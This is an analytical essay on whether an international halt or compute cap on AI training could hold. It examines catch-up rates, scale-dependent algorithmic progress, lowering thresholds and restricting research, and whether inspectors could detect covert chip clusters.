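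These lags are for a few well-equipped companies. The leading Chinese open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026 for which Epoch AI lists a figure took about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, several times the limit in MIRI's draft. Even running such a model can require more hardware than most people who download it have. The recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The evidence therefore shows that a handful of companies can stay within months of the frontier, but it gives much less support to the idea that many actors can train such models themselves.

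### If the frontier stood still

These figures all measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The question for a halt is how long the followers would take to reach the leaders' current level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, answering it requires a forecast of the followers' compute, their talent and the help they get from AI itself. It also requires a view on how much the followers' progress depends on the leaders.

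Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders, because the other two routes rely on what the leaders have already done.

Much of the help followers get from leaders is knowing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had several imitators within months. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, probably took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Followers also train on answers written by the leaders' models,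 which Epoch AI guesses can cut the compute they need several-fold.

During a halt, followers who only wanted to reach the cap would still have most of this help. The best models would still be in service, and everyone would know that their level was attainable. Some of the help would weaken, though. A follower aiming for last year's level can now learn from this year's stronger model, but under a halt no lawful model would be stronger than the target. Leaders could also restrict access to their best models.

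Some evidence suggests that catch-up would continue, at least partly, without the leaders' outputs. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from other models and still estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. Including those models changed the result little. The test is imperfect because developers often don't disclose whether they trained on another model's answers. Even so, the claim that more actors can reach the cap each year (A2) looks fairly safe as long as those actors can get the chips.

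Above the cap, however, nobody would have shown what works, and there would be no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI points out that if the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP, learning from larger models reduces the compute needed to match existing capability, but does not let another 10^25 FLOP run exceed it. So a catch-up rate of 10-fold or 20-fold a year is poor evidence that an actor at the cap can soon pass it (A3).

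Suppose an actor has just reached the cap and wants a model that would have taken ten times the frontier's compute on the day the halt began. If its methods kept improving 20-fold a year, it would need another nine months. If they improved only twofold a year once it had nobody to follow, it would need 3.3 years. Nobody can measure which rate would apply, because the leaders have never stopped. The delay would protect the halt only until the first violation, because once others learned that a stronger system existed, they could start catching up with it.

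### Would an American pause slow everyone?

The followers' dependence on the leaders also matters if only one country pauses. Drawing on the measured gap between American and Chinese models, Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would need about six months to draw level during an American pause. The lags found in 2026 suggest that this estimate is still reasonable, but it doesn't cover how fast the company would advance afterwards.

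*America First*, an essay written after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, raises the possibility that an American pause might be enough by itself. If Chinese companies advance largely by learning from American models, slowing American development would slow everyone, and no treaty would be needed. The essay's evidence is thin, consisting mostly of social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate of how much various sources contributed to Kimi K3. The essay calls the idea speculation and acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones now use.

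DeepSeek has developed methods of its own, including MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to work through long texts, and GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error with less compute. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests that they also do more than imitate, since a lab that only copied finished methods would have little reason to run so many experiments.

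However, the inventions that moved the frontier furthest mostly came from companies with abundant compute. Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the laws that relate scale to performance. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Kimi K3's release does little to settle how fast followers catch up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But Amodei's estimate was about hacking, and the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry reported in October fell within it.

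Six months is therefore probably about right for how long a Chinese company would take to reach the frontier after an American pause, but too short for how long anyone would take to pass it. To go further, Chinese laboratories would have to rely on their own methods and a much smaller supply of chips. They would probably advance more slowly than the Americans would have, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they would stop.

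A pause could also weaken some of the obstacles followers face. Many Chinese researchers now prefer to work in the United States, and some might go home if American frontier work ended. If American data centres stopped training frontier models, they would have spare computing power. Chinese companies can already rent chips through the cloud, so Chinese laboratories could use that spare power if the pause left such rentals legal.

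*America First* also considers a milder policy, in which American companies would delay releasing new capabilities but keep developing them internally. That might slow the followers and preserve the American lead, since followers could not learn from models they cannot use. It would not be a halt, because the companies would still be advancing the frontier.

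## Whether better methods carry small projects past a compute cap

A limit on compute prevents a dangerous system only while building one takes more compute than the rules allow. *The Closing Window* describes two ways better methods could change that. Developers in monitored data centres could build a dangerous system within the legal limit, which states would then have to lower. Developers elsewhere could build one on clusters too small to fall under the rules, so states would have to find and inspect many more clusters. How soon either happens depends on how fast methods improve when nobody may train larger models, and on how much of the improvement reaches small projects.

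### The erosion argument

Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks at the same rate. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough to reach that capability. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that their draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year if training uses 40% of the chips' capacity. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2,500 times as much. Repeating that run within a year would take about 40,000 H100s with today's methods. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of r each year, sixteen chips will be enough after ln 2,500 / ln r years. That is about seven years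 if r is 3, twelve if it is 1.9, and under three if it is 20.

| Years into the halt | H100s needed at 1.9× a year | H100s needed at 3× a year | H100s needed at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 21,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 4,400 | 100 |
| 3 | 5,800 | 1,500 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 165 | less than 1 |
| 7 | 450 | 18 | less than 1 |
| 10 | 65 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
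| 12 | 18 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Other assumptions shift these dates only a little. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic. The same cluster could then perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, which would cut the seven years to a little over six. Cheaper hardware doesn't change how many H100-equivalents a run needs, but it lets more people afford them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts that gain at about 1.3-fold a year.

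The yearly rate matters much more, and nobody has measured it under a cap. The threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023, when developers also trained ever larger models, and some of the apparent gain in methods may have come from that growth. The 20-fold figure is Scher's forecast for catching up with existing models, so it may not apply to passing the cap. The 1.9-fold figure is an estimate of progress in very small training runs, and most of that progress came from a single invention.

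### Why large runs gained more

If methods improved threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, they became about 22,000 times more efficient over that period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions and found that much of it appears only in large training runs.

They began with ablations, in which they replaced individual components of a small transformer, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each step), with older or simpler versions. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the leading earlier design, the components reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would predict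 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test, including better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design they fitted a curve relating training compute C to the loss above a floor of 1.9:

- transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives the compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C FLOP. The transformer needs less by a factor of roughly C^0.28 / 4,200, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. It needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, and about 1/340 to match one trained with 10^22 FLOP.

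The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning it saves proportionally more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues count one other such improvement, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. They estimate by extrapolation that, at the compute of a notable 2023 model, the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the correction by 3.7 and everything else they included by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,400, which is within a factor of seven of the 22,000 they set out to explain.

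This changes what the threefold rate means. A company that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have appeared to improve its methods every year, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. A series of ever larger models of this kind seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Gains of this sort would stop under a fixed cap on compute.

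The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, some 60,000 times less than the 2023 model. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents, in either direction, could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference. The ablation results are more reliable because they need no extrapolation.

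### Would a hard cap hold longer than MIRI expects?

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that if most past gains depended on larger runs, the threefold rate is too high for a world in which runs stop growing. A hard cap would then hold better than MIRI's team expects, and there would be less need to restrict research. Using an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept scaling up, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The smaller figure works out at 1.9-fold a year.

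The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while holding methods back. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that this growth would make inventions that help more at larger scale both more valuable and easier to notice. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so researchers could hardly avoid discovering the transformer.

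But 10^18 FLOP is a million times below the limit in MIRI's draft, and Forethought acknowledges that the rate would differ at another scale. By the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage is about 48 times larger at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^18. Multiplying 155 by 48 gives a gain of roughly 7,400-fold over eight years, which is again threefold a year. The curves are too uncertain at 10^24 FLOP for this figure to be reliable, but the calculation does show that a cap well below the frontier can still be high enough for developers to benefit greatly from an invention whose advantage grows with scale.

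The saving from a scale-dependent invention grows with the size of the model to be matched. A small project during a halt would be trying to match a very large model trained with older methods, so it would get a large saving.

The MIT results are therefore better evidence that erosion is uneven than of its average speed. Apart from the transformer and the correction of 2022, progress in the core training methods has been slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, puts it at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that pace, sixteen H100s would need 30 years to match today's frontier. But one more invention worth 352-fold would cut the gap from 2,500-fold to about sevenfold at once. MIRI's figure of seven years falls between these two cases and may not fit either.

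Forethought adds two caveats to the MIT paper. First, Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but other studies have found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, growing with compute in both cases. If those studies are right, even more of past progress depended on scale. Second, the paper leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning may have done more than anything else to improve AI in recent years, but nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale. Forethought thinks large models likely benefit more, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, though it calls the question deeply uncertain.

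Forethought also points out that past progress could understate what developers would achieve under a cap. If each new scale of compute makes different inventions possible, the inventions available at today's scale might be more numerous or more powerful than earlier ones. A cap would stop developers from moving to larger scales, but they could still search for inventions at the scales they had already reached.

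### Why test scores improve faster than loss

Estimates of slow progress in training methods and estimates of rapid catch-up on benchmarks, some of which reach 16-fold a year or more, measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compare how much compute different designs need to predict the same text equally well. Scher's estimates are based on test scores, which a developer can raise with better data or post-training without improving the underlying method.

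Better data can have a large effect. The February post examines nanochat, a small model that performs about as well as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73 and takes three hours on eight H100s. The post roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better training methods, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, even though this comparison uses test scores.

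Reasoning models help explain the higher rates of recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If ordinary progress is twofold a year, a step of that size makes it 20-fold in the year it happens. Scher's data include this step, so a rate based on them may not continue.

The fast estimates do have one advantage as evidence about a cap, because they come from models of the relevant size. The training run for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, was just below MIRI's limit, while the MIT experiments used millions of times less compute. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP could therefore still improve their models considerably through data and post-training. They would have no models above the cap to learn from, but reinforcement learning could still help, because a program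 can check a mathematical proof or run code without a better model's answer. A cap on training also wouldn't stop developers from getting more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer or giving it tools.

### Can researchers discover better methods with little compute?

A cap could also keep researchers from finding the methods that would get around it, if finding them required large computers. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and estimated how much compute its experiments took.

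About half of the 36 methods could have been developed by researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Both limits are stricter than the thresholds at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. Nine of the methods took almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and their inventors only had to show that the result was the same. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

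Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, but weighting them by importance doesn't strengthen the case for a cap. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A cluster of sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours. The most valuable invention in Barnett's list was therefore also one of those that took the least compute to test. A cap could more plausibly have prevented the 2022 correction to the use of data, because finding it took many large training runs.

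Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed companies and later tests at full scale, so they understate the compute these discoveries took. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully than those who had plenty. The compute used for innovations that needed a meaningful amount of training also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the typical cluster will have about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research, and MIRI's limits are at or below them.

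Small projects also need discoveries that work at their scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help only large models. The team tested several innovations on a model with 165 million parameters, a reduced version of GPT-2. The compute-dependent innovations either didn't help the model or made it slightly worse. Three compute-independent ones together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5.

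Josephson (2025), summarizing work with his co-authors in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, credits compute-dependent innovations with gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more, and with perhaps 99% of historical progress. Almost all of that comes from the transformer and designs based on it. He thinks restricting hardware would slow progress but not stop it, and that the remaining gains would make it hard for regulators to choose a safe threshold.

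The transformer doesn't fit neatly into either of Josephson's two categories. Gundlach and colleagues found that it beat the LSTM even in tiny models, though by a smaller margin. A researcher with a small cluster could have seen that it was better without knowing how much its advantage would grow with scale. Tom Davidson, another researcher, similarly objects that people can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. Josephson replies that what leading companies now call small experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. MIRI's draft would move clusters of that size into monitored facilities. Researchers could still try ideas at very small scale, but would find it much harder to test in secret which ones work at larger scale.

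### Lowering the limit

The simplest response to better methods is to lower the compute cap as they improve. The yearly reviews in Miotti's draft treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also describes, could keep up with a threefold gain but would be too slow for a 20-fold gain or for an invention that appeared soon after a review.

MIRI's draft allows faster changes, because the head of its technical body could immediately lower the limits on training runs and cluster size if delay posed a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. So either country could restore a limit that the technical body considered unsafe.

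Lower limits also affect more people. The limit of sixteen H100s has a wide margin today, but once small clusters could match the frontier, a threefold improvement in methods each year would force it down to a single chip within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues already expect the limit of sixteen to be hard to enforce, and suggest that it may have to fall to eight. Lowering it also works only if inspectors know that methods have improved, and a team that made a discovery in secret would have good reason not to tell them.

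### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of work as either prohibited or allowed under monitoring. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest somebody had broken the research ban. Research on narrow applications would remain legal.

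Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but want them anyway for three reasons: the steady threefold gain, the chance of a sudden large one, and the possibility of an entirely different kind of AI that needs little compute. The MIT results weaken the argument from steady gains but strengthen the argument from sudden ones, since so much past progress came from a single design. *The Closing Window* adds that states can lower a limit later, but it rates progress in methods as "almost impossible" to reverse, because states can hardly make researchers forget a method. This favours acting early, before anyone knows which estimate of the rate is right.

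There may be few enough researchers for governments to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Governments have done loosely similar things before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it, although the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In the 1990s, an international centre employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

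Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect model for restricting AI research, because a weapons programme also needs rare materials and large facilities. Barnett's catalogue suggests that an important AI experiment may need only a few chips. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that hides its military data centres from inspectors would probably hide its classified research too. Tracking a few hundred specialists would not be enough if newcomers could make the next discovery. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. The restrictions would be even less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

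The ban would also have considerable drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would have to be broad within AI, and that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. More efficient training makes useful systems cheaper as well as dangerous ones, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a better way to learn from medical images will also improve a general-purpose model. Banning more efficient chips would mean higher electricity use for every permitted purpose.

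A ban that failed to stop discoveries could still slow their spread. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he thinks this probably overstates the company's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could use the other 12 because others had published them. A small covert project would depend on other people's discoveries at least as much. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding, which are easier to control than what a researcher tries on a private machine. If Forethought is right that ordinary progress at a fixed scale is slow, these milder restrictions might be enough for many years.

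They would offer less protection against a single great discovery, which a small team could make and keep to itself. At a threefold yearly rate of improvement, even a tenfold discovery would bring forward the date at which small clusters match the frontier by about two years, perhaps without warning. The buffer in MIRI's limits gives some protection, because a 2,500-fold gap would still be 250-fold after one unexpected tenfold improvement.

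An entirely new approach to AI could make the gap irrelevant. Today's models learn from far more data than a person ever sees, which Scher and colleagues take as evidence that much more efficient methods exist. The February post predicts that a future kind of AI will need very little compute to reach human-level ability. This is speculation, and the post offers no working example. If it happened, a limit based on language models' compute needs would be far too high, and experience with those models would be little help in setting a new one. MIRI's draft allows the research ban to cover other approaches if they begin to look promising, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such work might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

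## Whether a project above the cap could stay hidden

As long as nobody can build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, a project that aims past the frontier needs many chips. Defenders of a halt infer that other states would notice such a project (B3), but a large project is not necessarily detectable. The number of chips it needs depends on how efficient training is, while the number that inspectors would notice depends on sales records, satellites and informers. A halt is safe from covert projects only if inspectors can reliably find even the smallest project that could exceed the cap.

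### What a frontier run takes

In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. That comes to $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 chip by itself draws 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling use most of the rest.

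In a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, computing speed doubled every nine months, while cost and power use doubled every year. If those trends continued, the largest site in September 2026 would have about four times the speed of Colossus in March 2025, or roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. It would have cost about $20 billion and would draw about 850 MW.

A single training run needs less than that. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest published run (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) in about five months. The table shows the same calculation for smaller clusters, using the cost and power per chip at Colossus. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues judged each size of cluster would be to find.

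| H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost | Time to repeat the largest published run | Can inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | $3.5 billion | 5 months | yes, hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | $350 million | 4 years | probably |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | $35 million | 40 years | unclear |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | $3.5 million | 400 years | difficult |

With today's methods, a project too small to find would need decades to match the frontier. But the margin is narrower than the table suggests, because a project that trained for two years would need about 20,000 chips, only twice the size at which intelligence services can probably locate it.

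In practice a covert project would need more compute than this. Companies with closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so the best current model may have taken more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A project trying to overtake everyone else would also need compute for its own experiments.

### How inspectors would find a site

Tracking can start at the factory because few firms make AI chips. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through sale to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

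Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Governments would start by comparing what owners declare with the last few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels.

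The buildings are also conspicuous. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve it. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, examines two cases in which such images provide an independent check on construction and operation, which is useful because public information about data centres is often incomplete.

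Power use will become weaker evidence over time. If computing speed doubles every nine months and power use only every year, the power needed for a given amount of computing halves about every three years. Inspectors who relied on power use would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, even if training methods did not improve.

Below about 10,000 chips, Scher and colleagues expect satellites to help less and power monitoring hardly at all. Sales records and whistleblowers remain useful down to the draft agreement's limit of sixteen chips. A data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. The agreement would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues think states would sign it only once fear of AI was widespread, so some people inside a secret project would share that fear, which is plausible but untested.

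If a site looked suspicious, another state could demand an inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An inspector who got inside would recognise a data centre immediately. Nuclear inspectors similarly relied on intelligence from member states in the cases of Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

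A large training run can be spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the draft's definition of a monitored cluster left a gap for such runs, and that the team has since tightened the definition.

Finding the chips does not reveal what their owners and tenants use them for. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in data centres run by cloud providers. The providers know where these chips are, but they do not share how much Chinese customers rent, if they know it. Even the low estimate is nearly seven times the 100,000 chips in the first row of the table.

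Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. MIRI's draft gives them physical access to do this, because current chips have no secure way to report how they are being used. Scher and colleagues estimate that a robust reporting mechanism is two to five years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic about verification in general. It concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, even on pessimistic assumptions, although some agreements would first require major investment in monitoring equipment.

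### How many chips could go missing

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a state might hide.

According to the team's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on the team's post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) by the time the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and America's countermeasures were competent. The 1.5% in the popular account is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range.

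The reader also cites the team's median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That number would fall within the interval only if the world had more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, at least five times the roughly 20 million sold since 2022 according to the cloud study. The estimate is for a deal several years from now, after much more construction.

Applied to 20 million chips, the same percentages give these amounts:

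| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Power when running | Time to repeat the largest published run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 30 MW | 2 years |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 150 MW | 5 months |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 450 MW | 7 weeks |

Acquiring chips and running them undetected are separate problems. In reply to the reader, the post's author says the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. The reader found this hard to square with the phrase about unambiguous evidence, but both statements could be true if a state can acquire chips without leaving proof and still be detected when it switches them on. At 450 MW, the 300,000 chips in the last row would use 50% more power than Colossus did in 2025. The author also says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

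Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a similar figure in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. About 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Much of the other 1% could belong to universities and small companies that aren't hiding it, but inspectors would have to find it in many more places.

American export controls are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether governments can track AI chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) estimates that they moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, though the number could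 be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The width of these intervals matters as much as their midpoints. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000 each. There is also no agreed total for comparison. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working back from what Chinese models need. An inspector who does not know how many chips a country has cannot tell how many chips the country's declaration leaves out.

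Export controls are harder to enforce than a halt would be in one respect, because the country that receives the chips has little reason to help. Under an agreement, China would have to search its own territory, and a company that had smuggled chips for ordinary business could register them and keep using them. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand over chips or offering them cheap electricity at monitored sites. These measures would probably bring in most privately held chips, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted to cheat, since it would be running the search.

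One Chinese project shows how much can go unnoticed even when nobody hides it. Local authorities in western China approved 39 data centres that were to hold more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, about 80,500 of them at one state-owned site in Xinjiang, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. With its chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the Xinjiang site alone could repeat the largest published training run in about six months.

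For *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, Bloomberg spoke to people who had worked on investigations of illegal chip exports and others who knew the Chinese black market. None had heard of the plan, and all doubted that a covert network could deliver so many chips undetected. Their doubt supports the view that projects of this size are hard to supply in secret. But Epoch AI's estimate implies that smugglers have moved several times that number of chips in total, and journalists revealed this plan using approvals that the authorities had not hidden.

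### A hundred thousand chips for six months

Suppose that a state keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents out of the register and trains one model on them for six months, or about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. At 40% of peak speed, the run uses

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is slightly more than the largest published estimate for any finished model. If the state used the same methods as that model's developer, its own model would be about as capable. Somewhat better methods would make it more capable, and the state would then have exceeded the cap if the published estimate is close to the true frontier.

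The cluster in this example costs $3.5 billion and uses as much power as 125,000 households, but it contains only 0.5% of the chips sold since 2022. To rule it out by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the world's stock. The AI Futures Project expects them to fall slightly short of that in a bad case, so B3 depends on somebody noticing the site.

Somebody would probably discover a site of 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues consider sites of that size hard to hide, and nobody else whose estimates appear here disagrees. A site of 10,000 chips matters more, because inspectors can only "probably" find it. It would need four years to match today's frontier, and better training methods keep shortening that time. If methods improved threefold a year, a two-year run to match today's frontier would need 20,000 chips now, fewer than 10,000 after about eight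 months, and fewer than 1,000 after 2.7 years. Each tenfold reduction in the smallest site that inspectors can find would extend the halt's protection by about two years at that rate, or by more than three if methods improved only 1.9-fold a year.

So the reply to the erosion argument is probably right at present. Whether it remains right for longer than a year or two depends on whether clusters of about 1,000 chips could stay hidden, which Scher and colleagues say is unclear. Satellite images and power use provide little evidence of clusters that small. Detection would have to rely mostly on sales records and whistleblowers, and the smuggling estimates give reason to doubt the records.

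### The share of chips or the number

Kokotajlo and MIRI's team draw different conclusions about the chips that inspectors would miss. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, because the speed of AI progress depends heavily on a project's compute. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to start a runaway burst of AI progress and gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

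Each view suits its own plan. Under Plan A, the share of chips is a reasonable measure of the danger because the lawful frontier keeps rising for years, so a covert project that passed today's frontier could still be far behind the models that everyone can use. The AI Futures Project wants most lawful progress to come from adding chips, arguing that better methods, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

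Under a halt, no lawful project advances, so a covert project only has to exceed a fixed cap. The number of chips this takes does not depend on how many the rest of the world owns. With 300,000 chips, or 1.5% of the present stock, a project could repeat the largest published training run in seven weeks. The decade in Astral Codex Ten's account is the time needed to gain a decisive advantage, and a project could exceed the cap long before then. How much that early violation would matter depends on how far above the cap AI becomes dangerous.

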